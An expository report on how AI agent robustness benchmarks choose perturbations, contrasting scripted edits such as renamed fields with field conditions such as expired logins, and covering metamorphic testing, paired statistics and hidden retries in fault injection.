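# Convenience bias in choosing perturbations for agent robustness tests

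## What a perturbation test is and what makes one cheap

A perturbation test measures whether an AI agent still completes a task after the tester changes the task, its inputs or its surroundings. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the previous one. It acts by calling tools, such as functions that search a database or change a booking, or by operating a web browser.

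Testers usually start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing agents. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) breaks a task into four parts: a description in ordinary language, a starting state, a set of tools, and a verifier that checks whether the final state meets the goal. In one travel task, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger named Bob. The starting database holds two flights, priced at 500 and 300, and the run passes only if Bob has a confirmed seat on the cheaper one at the end.

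Software testers call the rule or program that makes this decision an oracle. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, calls it a "grader". Its example is also a flight booking. The agent may end the conversation by saying it has booked the flight, but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

The harness is the program that runs the agent on the tasks, connects it to the tools and records the outcome. Tool requests and replies pass through it, so it is a natural place to introduce a perturbation.

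### One test from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent for an earlier departure. The harness first runs the task unchanged. The agent looks up the customer's flight and a tool returns this record, which comes from a Princeton study of reliability by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*:

```
{"flight_number": "HAL123",
 "scheduled_departure_time_est": "14:00:00",
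 "status": "confirmed"}
```

The agent finds an earlier flight and changes the booking. The oracle compares the final database with the expected state and records a pass or fail.

For the perturbed run, the tester puts a short function between the tool and the agent. The same lookup now returns:

```
{"status": "success", "data":
  {"flightNumber": "HAL123",
   "scheduledDepartureTimeEst": "2:00 PM",
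   "status": "CONFIRMED"}}
```

The keys have changed from snake_case to camelCase, the time from a 24-hour to a 12-hour clock, and the flight's status to capitals. The whole record now sits inside an outer wrapper. The function also renames the inputs that the agent must supply, such as `reservation_id` to `reservationId`, and translates them back before the tool runs, so the change never reaches the database. The harness restores the starting state, runs the task again, and applies the same oracle with the same target.

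Over a whole benchmark this procedure yields two accuracies, and dividing one by the other gives the retention ratio:

retention ratio = accuracy under perturbation ÷ accuracy on the unchanged tasks

Say an agent solves 40 of 50 unchanged tasks (0.80) and 34 of 50 with the altered records (0.68). Its retention ratio is 0.68 ÷ 0.80 = 0.85. A weaker agent that falls from 10 solved tasks to 4 loses the same 12 percentage points, but its ratio is 0.40.

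Dividing the perturbed score by the clean score can change which benchmark shows the larger loss. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on two benchmarks and normalised by the clean score, so that weak models would not look robust merely because their scores had little room to fall. On APEX-Agents, which covers work in banking, consulting and law, the average score fell by 15.3 points, from 70.3 to 55.0. On Toolathlon, which covers tool use across software applications, it fell by 6.6 points, from 25.0 to 18.4. But the retention ratio was lower on Toolathlon (0.74) than on APEX-Agents (0.78), so Toolathlon had the larger proportional loss.

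Small benchmarks make the ratio noisy. In the 50-task example, one extra failure moves it by 0.025, and an agent may well fail a task today that it passed yesterday, so careful testers run each task several times. Some, including Rabanser and colleagues, also cap the ratio at 1, so an agent that happens to do better under perturbation counts as unharmed.

### Why the answer key survives the change

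Oracles often take the most work in testing, because somebody has to determine the right result for every input. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to generate further tests without assuming an oracle. The tester states a metamorphic relation, which specifies how a change to the input should change the result or leave it the same. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, illustrates this with squaring. A number and its negative have the same square, so a tester can run a squaring program on 7.31 and −7.31 and compare the outputs without knowing what either should be. Writing the relation takes effort only once, and it then applies to as many inputs as a script can produce.

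Gupta adapts the idea to agents by comparing end states instead of wording. Two versions of a request form a pair if both should leave the system in the same final state, whatever steps the agent takes. The flight test relies on such a relation, since the same record in another notation should lead to the same bookings. The benchmark already includes the right answer for the original task, and because of this relation, that answer also applies to the renamed, reordered and reformatted copies.

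Most of the savings in a perturbation test come from making it deterministic. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) defines each perturbation template as a deterministic rule that turns a clean task into an altered one. The study ran 15,456 test instances across seven models, using 16 simulated tools with fixed outputs, and did not need a language model to judge the results.

The saving depends on the relation being true, which is less certain for some edits than for others. Renaming a key is almost guaranteed to leave the content unchanged, but rephrasing a request can change what it means. Terragni's group hand-checked 937 apparent violations from tests of language models on text tasks and found that about 62% were real faults. False alarms can arise when a paraphrase changes the meaning or when two different answers are both acceptable. An oracle that reads a database should prevent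 many of the second kind, but it cannot correct for a paraphrase that asks for something else.

Deleting information can also make a benchmark's answer key inadequate. Xu and colleagues alter four kinds of input (the user's request, written procedures, earlier context and tool descriptions) by removing, adding or falsifying content. The benchmarks' own oracles remained usable after additions and falsifications, but not always after removals. In one acquisition task, the edit removed a valuation multiple needed for the calculation. The correct figure was still 5,871.6 million dollars, but the agent could no longer reach it unaided, so the testers added a rule that the agent must ask for the missing number before a simulated user supplies it.

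### Scripted edits and field conditions

All the changes so far are scripted edits, perturbations that a tester makes by changing text or data. A field condition is a circumstance of real use that involves time, accumulated state or other actors. To produce one, testers use fault injection, deliberately causing errors, delays or corrupted responses while a system runs. *WAREX* (2025) does this for browser agents by routing their traffic through a proxy. Network errors cut success on WebArena, a set of browser tasks, from 12.4% to 3.7%, a retention ratio of 0.30.

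Much of the difference in effort between perturbations comes from what has to keep running while the agent works. In the table below, "stored state" means state that the perturbation must maintain beyond the task's database.

| Perturbation | Example | Running clock? | Stored state? | Second actor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scripted edits** | | | | |
| Renaming | `flight_number` becomes `flightNumber` | No | No | No |
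| Reordering | Fields or search results in another order | No | No | No |
| Value shift | 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM | No | No | No |
| Rephrasing | "Cancel my plan" becomes "end my plan" | No | No | No |
| **Field conditions** | | | | |
| Slow page | A button appears eight seconds late | Yes | No | No |
| Authentication flow | A login expires halfway through a booking | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, if a person must approve a code |
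| Rate limit | A service refuses calls beyond a quota per minute | Yes | Yes | Only if others share the quota |
| Concurrency | Another customer takes the last seat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pop-up | A consent notice covers the page | Sometimes | Sometimes, if dismissing it should last | No |
| Drifting long-lived state | Saved preferences go out of date over weeks | Yes | Yes | Usually |

The clock can be simulated. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark with a changing environment, pauses its simulated clock while the model produces a response and then resumes it with a matching offset, so that an outage at the model's provider does not distort the test's timing. A second actor makes a test harder to repeat, because events from two sources rarely arrive in the same order twice. In *Async-RBench* (2026), a main agent keeps working while its subagents run, and a controller releases each subagent's result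 only when the task has reached a preset state. Without this kind of control, a tester could not tell whether a second run had failed because of the agent or because of the order of arrival.

Field conditions can also change the right answer. If another customer takes the last seat, the oracle needs a new target, and possibly a rule about what the agent should tell the person who wanted it. Even for simple runtime faults, Zheng and colleagues had to specify whether the agent should retry, since a timeout may be worth retrying but a refusal of permission usually is not.

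Many testers avoid the effort of creating the real condition by using a stand-in that is easier to produce. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 22 types of perturbation and classes eleven as made by rule and five as made by a language model. The harness produces the other six during the run by replacing the result of the agent's first tool call with an error. In this benchmark, a rate limit is one message with the code 429 ("too many requests"), and a login failure is one message with the code 401 or 403. An agent that repeats the correct call on its next turn earns full credit.

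That set-up doesn't count calls or measure waits, and an immediate retry succeeds, though under a real quota it would probably be refused again. The name of a perturbation is therefore a poor guide to its group, since a "rate limit" can need a clock and a counter or can be just a line of text.

### Convenience bias

In this report, convenience bias is a skew in what a test covers that arises when designers choose perturbations because they are easy to generate. It is not an established term in agent testing. Some teaching material on research with human subjects, such as Simply Psychology's *Convenience Sampling*, uses the phrase for the selection bias that convenience sampling can cause.

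Convenience sampling is a standard term. *Sampling in epidemiological research* describes it as choosing an easily accessible, non-random part of the population under study to get a cheap estimate of the truth. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply the term to AI in *Measuring what Matters*. They reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 12.3% took their tasks solely from readily accessible datasets and another 27.0% did so in part. In one of their examples, questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, contain numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score on them would not predict performance on larger numbers.

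Those percentages describe where benchmark tasks come from and don't directly measure anything about perturbations. The analogy is also loose, because a pollster who questions passers-by knows roughly what population the sample should represent, while a designer of perturbations often has no such reference. Few people have written down an agent's operational profile, which is how often it encounters different conditions in real use. Without one, it is hard to say how unrepresentative a selection of perturbations is.

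The charge of convenience bias combines a factual claim and an evaluative one, which need different evidence. The factual claim is that ease of generation influences which perturbations designers choose. A count showing more renamings than expired logins is consistent with this but does not establish it, since a designer might pick renamings because field names do change in real interfaces. Designers' stated reasons and records of their decisions are better evidence. The evaluative claim is that the resulting scores mislead people who rely on them. This could be false even if the factual claim is true, provided that agents that cope with renamed fields also cope with expired logins. It also depends on how the score is used. A team checking whether yesterday's update broke anything can accept narrower coverage than a company deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds unsupervised.

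People who disagree about the evaluative claim disagree first about what agents meet in use. Zhou and colleagues think a type of perturbation is worth measuring only if deployed systems fail in that way, and they tie each of their 22 types to a bug report or a peer-reviewed study. A bug report shows that a failure happened at least once, but not how often agents meet it.

People also disagree about whether testers can simulate field conditions faithfully with reasonable effort. A single error message may be the sensible choice if a convincing expired login takes weeks to build and breaks with every change to the website, but there is much less reason to settle for the message if a reusable component can simulate the expired login.

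Only tests of the same agents on two kinds of perturbation can show whether robustness to one predicts robustness to the other. Xu and colleagues give some reason not to assume it does. They applied the same twelve families of edits to both of their benchmarks, and the ten models' robustness rankings on the two were almost unrelated. Kimi-K3, the most robust model on APEX-Agents, ranked in the middle on Toolathlon. With 25 tasks per benchmark, some of that difference may be noise. Both sets of tests also used edits to text and tool descriptions, so they differed from each other much less than a renamed field differs from a shared quota.

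## The case for perturbations that a script can generate

Benchmark designers who favour scripted edits mainly argue that such edits give better measurements. The answer key still works after the edit, other people can repeat the run, a failure can be traced to the one thing that changed, and the tasks can come from existing benchmarks. Scripted edits also cost less, so designers can afford more tasks and more repeats. Much of this argument grew out of a bad experience with live services.

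### What happened to ToolBench

ToolBench, released in 2023, tested whether language models could use many real online services through their APIs, the interfaces that let one program call another. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reran four of its published set-ups months later, and all four scored below their original pass rates. When the group called the services directly, only 44.4% of the calls succeeded, because many services were unavailable and some refused the benchmark's access key. Scores fell further when the group switched off a share of the working services. A newer model could therefore have scored lower because it was worse or because more services were unavailable when it was tested.

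Guo and colleagues' remedy was a virtual server with three layers. It first looks for a stored response to the same call. If there is none, it tries the real service, and if that fails, GPT-4 writes a plausible response from the service's documentation and up to five real examples. The server stores whatever comes back, so the next agent to make that call gets the same answer. With this server in place, switching off half of the services changed scores no more than they normally varied. Guo and colleagues treat this stability as part of the definition of a benchmark, since scores must be comparable over time.

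The services caused only part of the trouble. ToolBench also used GPT-3.5 to judge whether each task was solvable, and its verdicts on identical tasks changed between runs. The group replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 and drew up a fixed list of 765 solvable tasks out of 1,100. An oracle that compares a result with a stored answer avoids inconsistent verdicts.

This stability made the simulated services less realistic. In a follow-up, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reported a significant gap between the responses that prompted language models invent and those of real services. They trained a dedicated simulator on about 95,000 pairs of requests and responses, most of them successful. When they cleaned the recorded calls, they removed failures such as temporary outages and kept about 10,000 that came from faulty parameters. The simulator could therefore learn how a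 service rejects a bad request, but had little chance to learn how one behaves during an outage. This filtering is reasonable for comparing how well models use tools, but it deliberately removes a condition that agents face in the field.

Other designers share the motive. According to *LiveMCPBench* (2025), most tool-use benchmarks simulate their interfaces because real ones are unstable, though its designers think a newer standard for connecting models to tools makes real interfaces stable enough to test with.

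### ToolRobustBench

In August 2026, Zheng and colleagues went further and used no outside services. They wrote 40 tools that run locally, in 12 groups ranging from weather and unit conversion to calendars, support tickets and security, and sampled 16 of the tools for the main experiment. In one task, the user wants to get from a hotel to an expo by metro and asks for the route as well as the travel time. The model should call `calculate_route` rather than the related `estimate_travel_time`, and the answer is always 9 km and 22 minutes. The group ran the correct call for every candidate task and kept only the tasks for which it produced the expected result.

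Templates then altered these tasks in four ways. The table gives average success across the seven models, with retention ratios calculated from those averages.

| Family | What the template changes | Success | Drop in points | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 97.9% | n/a | n/a |
| Tool interface | Names and descriptions of tools | 91.8% | 6.1 | 0.94 |
| User intent | The request, made indirect, vague, cluttered or contradictory | 77.3% | 20.6 | 0.79 |
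| Runtime environment | Messages about timeouts, outages and partial results | 68.8% | 29.1 | 0.70 |
| Tool output | The content of the returned record | 45.5% | 52.4 | 0.46 |

The four families contain 14 subtypes, each in a light, medium and heavy version. Each version has 48 instances, so each model ran on 48 × 14 × 3 = 2,016 altered instances and 192 clean ones (48 for each family), or 2,208 in total. All seven models together ran on 15,456. Average success was 86.9% on the light versions and 49.1% on the heavy ones.

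These results suggest that even quick, scripted edits can be difficult enough to make a test informative. Average success was 46.0% on the subtype that renames the keys of a returned record, reorders its fields or changes its nesting, much like the edit to the flight record in the previous section. Renaming the tools themselves hardly mattered, with 93.0% success. Agents that can query a tool again might cope better than models did in these single-step tasks.

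Zheng and colleagues kept everything local because live services are volatile, while fixed tools make both the correct answers and the scoring reproducible. They note that production would add authentication, rate limits, side effects that change stored state, error messages that differ between vendors, and dependencies across long tasks. Their runtime perturbations are simulated, so the model reads a timeout message without any actual delay. They expect the general lesson, that success without perturbations does not predict robustness, to hold for live services too, but they regard the exact success rates and the runtime results as more specific to their set-up. Reading the 68.8% as a forecast for real outages therefore goes beyond their conclusions.

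### Tracing a failure to its source

A developer wants to know what to fix as well as how often the agent fails, and the visible error can be misleading. For example, if an edit gives a tool an obscure name and the model picks the wrong tool, it will fill in arguments for that tool. The log will then show incorrect arguments, even though the obscure name caused the mistake.

Zheng and colleagues divide a tool call into four stages: choosing the tool, understanding its specification, filling in the arguments, and handling what comes back. A fifth measure records whether the whole task succeeded. Their scorer works through a fixed series of checks:

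1. Did the model make a call, and was the format valid?
2. Does the named tool exist, and is it the right one?
3. Are the required arguments present, with the right values?
4. Did the execution, or the decision after it, succeed?

This gives the visible error, which the scorer compares with the errors that this family of edits should cause directly. If the visible error is a known knock-on effect, the scorer works backwards to the earliest stage that could have produced it. In the interface family, 35% of failures had a source other than the visible error.

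The group checked these diagnoses in two ways. First, it found that correcting the output at the blamed stage would have rescued the task in 71 of 98 failures. Second, it tried repairs on one model, GPT-5.4 mini. For altered tool names, the diagnosis was a wrong choice of tool, and printing a familiar name beside the altered one raised success from 21 of 30 tasks to all 30. Altered requests had the same diagnosis, and as expected, telling the model to reason step by step about its arguments didn't help. It solved 21 of 30 tasks both before and after. The samples are small, but few live tests could support this kind of experiment. If an agent fails to book a flight on a real website, the cause might be the model, a slow script, a moved button or a new price.

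Diagnosis was weakest for the runtime edits, which came closest to field conditions. Correcting the blamed stage fixed none of the sampled runtime failures, because those tasks also require a later judgement about the state of the system, such as whether to retry. Testing one change at a time also misses interactions. When the group combined edits from two families, average success at the heavy level was 20.0%, compared with 29.2% for the harder of the two edits alone. Agents in real use may well meet several problems at once, so single-change results could overstate their success even if every diagnosis is right.

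### Why pairing matters

Scripted edits also allow a sharper statistical comparison, because the tester can run exactly the same task with and without the change. Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks in both versions:

| | Passes perturbed | Fails perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes clean** | 136 | 24 |
| **Fails clean** | 8 | 32 |

It passes 160 clean tasks (80%) and 144 perturbed ones (72%), a drop of 8 points. The usual tool for such data is McNemar's test, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) applies to two measurements on the same items. Only the tasks whose outcome changed enter the test, because the other 168 carry no information about a difference. If the perturbation had no effect, the 32 changed outcomes should split about evenly between new failures and new successes. The test measures how far the actual split is from even:

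z = (24 − 8) ÷ √(24 + 8) = 16 ÷ 5.66 ≈ 2.8

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 200 tries. (The version in that study includes a small correction, which lowers z to about 2.7 here.)

Now suppose the tester has only the two totals, or used different tasks for the two runs. The calculation must then allow for the possibility that one set of tasks was simply harder:

z = 0.08 ÷ √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 200 + 0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 200) = 0.08 ÷ 0.0425 ≈ 1.9

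This is just below 1.96, the conventional threshold for significance. The tester would need about 450 tasks per condition, instead of 200, to match the strength of the paired result.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the gain with a formula for comparing two models on the same questions. It applies equally to one agent in two conditions, A and B, on n tasks:

variance of the difference = (variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B) ÷ n

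The covariance is positive when the same tasks tend to be hard in both conditions. The stronger this tendency, the more noise the subtraction removes. Miller calls the reduction "free" because it needs no extra runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired comparison as a general practice.

Pairing doesn't remove the agent's own randomness. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each of six agent configurations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks. The score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run a tester saw. Some of the 32 changed outcomes in the example would probably have changed without any perturbation. A tester can estimate how many by running the clean tasks twice, which is easier when the tools are local and every run starts from the same state.

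### How a changing website weakens the pairing

Imagine that the tester runs the clean tasks on a live website on Monday and the perturbed ones on Thursday. In between, the site has changed its stock and moved some buttons, so some tasks have become harder and others easier. If this adds 20 changed outcomes in each direction, the net drop is still 16 tasks, but the split is now 44 to 28:

z = (44 − 28) ÷ √(44 + 28) = 16 ÷ 8.49 ≈ 1.9

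Pairing no longer helps here, because two unrelated runs with pass rates of 80% and 72% would produce almost the same table, with about 45 outcomes changing from pass to fail and 29 from fail to pass.

Changes that push results in one direction are worse, because a larger set of tasks won't correct the error. If a new checkout page breaks ten more tasks before the perturbed runs, the tester will wrongly attribute an extra 5-point drop to the perturbation. Running the two versions of each task close together, in random order, helps with gradual changes, but not when the agent's first run changes the site, for example by booking the only cheap seat.

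*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 image classifiers on the same pictures before and after various changes. With digital corruptions, which a script can apply, the variance of the paired comparison was about a third of the unpaired variance. (In the 200-task example, the ratio is 0.42.) The ratio was 0.55 when a camera photographed the pictures from a screen and 0.87 when it photographed prints, so pairing lost most of its value for prints. Part of the increase is due to severity. For photographs of a screen alone, the ratio rose from 0.47 in mild conditions to 0.95 in extreme ones. A field condition that makes an agent fail nearly every task would also weaken the pairing, even in a perfectly repeatable simulation.

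This is an argument for controlling the environment, and scripted edits are only the easiest way to do that. A simulated website with a resettable database and clock would also preserve the pairing for many field conditions.

### Reusing tasks and relations

A script can apply the same edit to any benchmark whose oracle still works after the edit. *AgentPerturb*, for instance, used two existing benchmarks. Fault injection can also reuse tasks, as *WAREX* did by putting a proxy in front of WebArena, so this advantage is a matter of degree.

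The saving also starts only once somebody has a valid metamorphic relation. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind ToolRobustBench, survey 93 studies in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* and describe the manual work of finding relations and building valid transformations as a long-standing obstacle. Terragni suggests that teams start with five to ten relations for their own system, run them whenever the model or prompt changes, and check whether the failure rate changes. Even an imperfect relation is useful for this, because its false alarms should stay roughly constant between versions.

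### Easy edits can be wrong

The main objection is that an edit may change more than the tester intended. Terragni's group provides the largest body of evidence. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated metamorphic relations explicitly, and catalogued 191 relations for 24 kinds of text task. They implemented 36 of these relations and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using four existing datasets. The models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average, ranging from almost none to 80% depending on the relation.

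In the hand check mentioned in the previous section, an average of about 38% of the violations were false alarms. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), which describes the testing tool, reports false-positive rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause was a faulty edit. For example, a language model that was asked to add a spelling mistake turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which a model should not be expected to answer the same way. Other false alarms came from the comparison of answers, such as when a model described the relation between Charles I and Charles II once as "son" and once as "successor".

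Even in a precise comparison, a moderate number of faulty edits can undo a result. Suppose that 38% of the 24 new failures in the 200-task example, about nine, were caused by faulty edits. Without those nine tasks, the split is 15 to 8, the drop is under 4 points, and z is about 1.5, so the paired test no longer detects a drop. This is a pessimistic case for agent tests, since many of them use safer edits, such as renaming, and an oracle that reads a database.

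Repeating the test doesn't help separate real faults from false alarms either. When Cho and colleagues reran the failing tests nine more times, 21% of the violations they had judged to be real faults recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms that came from a faulty edit. This is expected, since the faulty text is the same every time, but a tester who trusts only repeatable failures will keep a larger share of the bad edits than of the real faults.

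ToolRobustBench has a similar weakness. Its hardest subtype deletes evidence from the returned record, and average success was only 14.2%. Zheng and colleagues asked a person to recover the answer from the altered record alone, and the person succeeded at least partly in 41 of 60 cases, but in only 7 of the 20 heavy ones. In the other 13, the expected answer apparently depended on information no longer in the record. Leaving out this subtype raises average success for the tool-output family from 45.5% to about 56%. The family is still the hardest of the four, but part of its 52-point drop is an artefact.

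A tester can reduce such errors by checking a sample of edits by hand, or by choosing relations that are hard to get wrong. Cho and colleagues did the latter to some extent. They give five grounds for choosing their 36 relations:

- an earlier testing framework had included them
- they were in common use across tasks
- they suited many tasks although somebody had proposed them for one
- they were specific to a task
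- they were easy to understand, "to reduce misimplementation"

The last ground is a preference for simplicity, which helps validity because a relation that the programmer misunderstands produces false alarms. The group still accepted some relations that were awkward to automate, since simple functions sufficed for only 15 of the 36 and a language model had to carry out the rest. However, none of the five grounds concerns how often users would produce the altered inputs.

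## The case that ease of generation decides what gets tested

A robustness test can end up without expired logins or shared quotas even if nobody decides to avoid them. The argument for convenience bias is that a few sensible decisions, taken one after another, are enough. Imagine a team that wants to know how well an airline's agent copes with changes in its environment:

1. It starts from an existing benchmark, because writing tasks and answer keys is slow.
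2. It keeps only the changes that the benchmark's oracle can still score. Renaming a field qualifies. Letting another customer take the last seat does not, because the stored answer is then wrong.
3. Among the remaining changes, it prefers those that need no running clock and no stored state beyond the task's database. A login that expires halfway through a booking drops out here, even though the correct booking stays the same.
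4. It names the result after the thing it set out to measure, "environment robustness".

The previous section gave good reasons for reusing tasks and keeping the answer key valid. The filtering would do little harm if the team called its result "robustness to reformatted records". But a manager who reads "environment robustness" may well assume the test included slow pages and expired logins.

### Traces of these decisions in published tests

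Designers choose their source benchmarks partly for practical reasons. Zhou and colleagues built AgentRobustBench from five benchmarks, which they picked because the licences allow redistribution, the tasks cover the main formats for tool calls, and the models they wanted to compare came from research that used the same benchmarks. They kept 199 tasks, each with a valid and unique correct call. One of the five, ToolEyes, has no single correct tool that a rival tool could imitate, so they skipped 12 of their 22 perturbation types there.

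Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used τ-bench, which simulates customer service, partly because comparing the final database with a target shows unambiguously whether the agent succeeded. They ran only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, since earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

The preference for changes that need no clock or stored state is harder to document, because designers rarely explain what they left out. The most explicit statement is about training. Zhou and colleagues excluded runtime errors from their training data because static data cannot express them without a custom environment. Rabanser and colleagues come close when they write, in their plans for future work, that testing agents over hours or days requires new infrastructure to keep the environment running. They limited their own runs to five minutes per airline task and ten minutes per task on their other benchmark,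 so a one-hour login could not expire during a run unless the harness simulated the clock.

Such statements show that some projects left out some conditions because of the effort involved, but not that effort usually outweighs other considerations, such as the need for a repeatable comparison.

Some omissions have a different cause. tianpan.co's *The Fault You Never Inject* (2026), a practitioner's essay, argues that fault tests should include tool results that arrive quickly, look plausible and are wrong. A script could produce such a result by changing one number, so ease of generation can't explain why a test lacks them. The oracle is a more likely obstacle, because someone has to decide what an agent should do about a wrong price it can't check.

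### The Princeton environment edits

Rabanser and colleagues provide an unusually well-documented example, because they report their settings and say what is missing. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Besides the airline tasks, they used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Their twelve metrics cover robustness and also whether an agent behaves the same way in repeated runs, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do.

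Three of the twelve metrics are retention ratios: one for changes to the environment, one for injected faults and one for rephrased prompts. The group describes environment robustness as insensitivity to changes in the operating environment that preserve meaning, such as new data formats, renamed parameters and evolving tool interfaces. It measures this broad concept with structural edits, which it calls a "tractable proxy". The edits come in three strengths:

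| Strength | What the script changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Naming conventions for fields and parameters | `reservation_id` becomes `reservationId` |
| Medium | Also dates, times and numbers, the wrapping of responses, and the style of instructions | 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM |
| Severe | Also abbreviations, nesting, irrelevant context and noise in tool output | `flight_number` becomes `flt_no` |

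The published scores come from the medium setting. None of the three strengths includes a delay, a session that can expire or a second actor.

On GAIA, some of the edits change the user's request rather than the agent's surroundings. In the printed example, a question about the population of Paris gains a "please" and a "thank you", loses the capital letter in "Paris", and has its date written out in words. The GAIA score for environment robustness therefore partly measures how well the agent handles a slightly odd question.

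The phrase "tractable proxy" partly supports the charge of convenience bias, because it shows that the group knew of a broader concept and chose a manageable part of it. But a change can be tractable because it is easy to generate or because it is easy to score and repeat, and the phrase does not specify which. The group also gives a reason unrelated to effort: real services change their field order or date format without warning, and an agent that relies on the old format will break.

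### Scores near the ceiling

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, lists retention ratios for all 15 models on both benchmarks. The averages below are calculated from those ratios.

| Perturbation | Lowest model | Average | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected faults | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Environment edits | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Rephrased prompts | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

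Eight of the 15 models scored 1.00 under injected faults, and 13 scored at least 0.90 under environment edits. Rabanser and colleagues call these ceiling effects. When nearly every model scores near the maximum, the test can hardly rank them and doesn't show how much more disruption they could take. The severe setting might have separated the models better.

Small differences near the top also mean little on the airline tasks, because for an agent that solves 21 of the 26, each extra failure in a single pass lowers its ratio by about 0.05.

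Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations cover "a limited slice of the environmental disruptions agents encounter in deployment". Missing examples include schema migrations (changes to how a database is organised), new API versions and shifting document layouts, and they call for benchmarks that generate such shifts programmatically. These are mostly larger structural changes. Their research agenda covers conditions that build up over time in a separate part, on long sessions and the gradual drift of an agent's files and memory.

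The dashboard labels the environment scores "Struct", short for structural, which describes the edits well. The paper uses a broader label, environment robustness, and concludes that models handle "genuine technical failures" gracefully, although the harness injected those failures. A reader who sees only that conclusion would not learn how the failures came about or how many reached the agent.

### A cheap change that did separate the models

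The third robustness score, based on rephrased prompts, complicates the case for convenience bias. Rabanser and colleagues needed little more than a page of instructions to have GPT-4o write five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Yet they found that rephrasing distinguished the models better than either of the other perturbations, a pattern they called counterintuitive.

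Most of the difference comes from GAIA. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows retention of 0.66 to 1.00 under rephrasing and at least 0.91 for every model under environment edits. Under injected faults, one model fell to 0.62 and the rest kept at least 0.95. On the airline tasks, Princeton's *Benchmark* page covers 13 of the models and shows similar ranges under rephrasing (0.74 to 1.00) and environment edits (0.72 to 1.00).

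Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline system limits the damage from a slightly misread request, because only a few sequences of tool calls make sense there and the agent still ends up following one of them. On GAIA, a misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps build on the mistake.

A change that is easy to generate can still be hard for an agent to handle. Rephrasing is probably also common in real use, since people type in fragments and abbreviations. A designer who chose it purely for convenience would still have a relevant test. Convenience bias is a stronger objection to formatting edits than to scripted edits in general.

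Some of the spread may come from faulty paraphrases. One printed task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the most recent census. One of its variants names Paris, which removes a step, and specifies only "recent" census data, which might permit a different answer. Because the group generated the variants once and stored them, every model would have received the same faulty ones, but some models may have guessed the original meaning more often than others.

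### How often an injected fault reaches the agent

The fault test is closer to field conditions than the environment edits are. The harness wraps the agent's calls to tools and APIs. Each call has a 0.20 probability of triggering a fault, and the harness then draws one of seven fault types. The last column of the table shows how often the agent would see each type, as calculated below.

| Fault | Probability once triggered | Share of all calls on which the agent sees it |
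|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 30% | 0.63% |
| Server error (code 500) | 25% | 0.53% |
| Rate limit (code 429) | 20% | 0.42% |
| Network error | 15% | 0.32% |
| Incomplete response | 5% | 0.11% |
| Malformed response | 3% | 0.06% |
| Empty response | 2% | 0.04% |

The paper's main text also mentions authentication faults, but none of the seven types is an expired or refused login.

The last column is small because of what happens after a fault is triggered. In the printed pseudocode, the wrapper does not return the fault at once. It makes up to three attempts to recover, which succeed with probability 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If any of them succeeds, the wrapper runs the tool normally and the agent receives the ordinary result. The agent sees the fault only if all three attempts fail:

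probability that all three fail = 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105

probability that a call shows the agent a fault = 0.20 × 0.105 = 0.021

So the agent sees a fault on about 2.1% of calls. For a run with 20 calls, the chance of seeing at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.021)²⁰ ≈ 0.35

If every triggered fault reached the agent, the chance would be:

1 − (1 − 0.20)²⁰ ≈ 0.99

The appendix describes these attempts as retries by the agent, but the pseudocode places them inside the wrapper, before anything returns to the agent. This matters because the metric is meant to show whether the agent itself retries, looks for another route or gives up.

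The simulated faults also clear quickly. The wrapper waits 0.1 seconds after the first failed attempt, 0.2 after the second and 0.3 after the third, so a "timeout" that reaches the agent has taken about 0.6 seconds. The type of fault doesn't affect recovery, so a rate limit clears as readily as a dropped connection, with no quota or call count.

To see how much the hidden retries could affect a score, take an agent that fails its task whenever it sees a fault and is otherwise unaffected. Its retention ratio equals the chance of a run without any visible fault:

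| Calls per run | Ratio with the printed retries | Ratio if every fault surfaced |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

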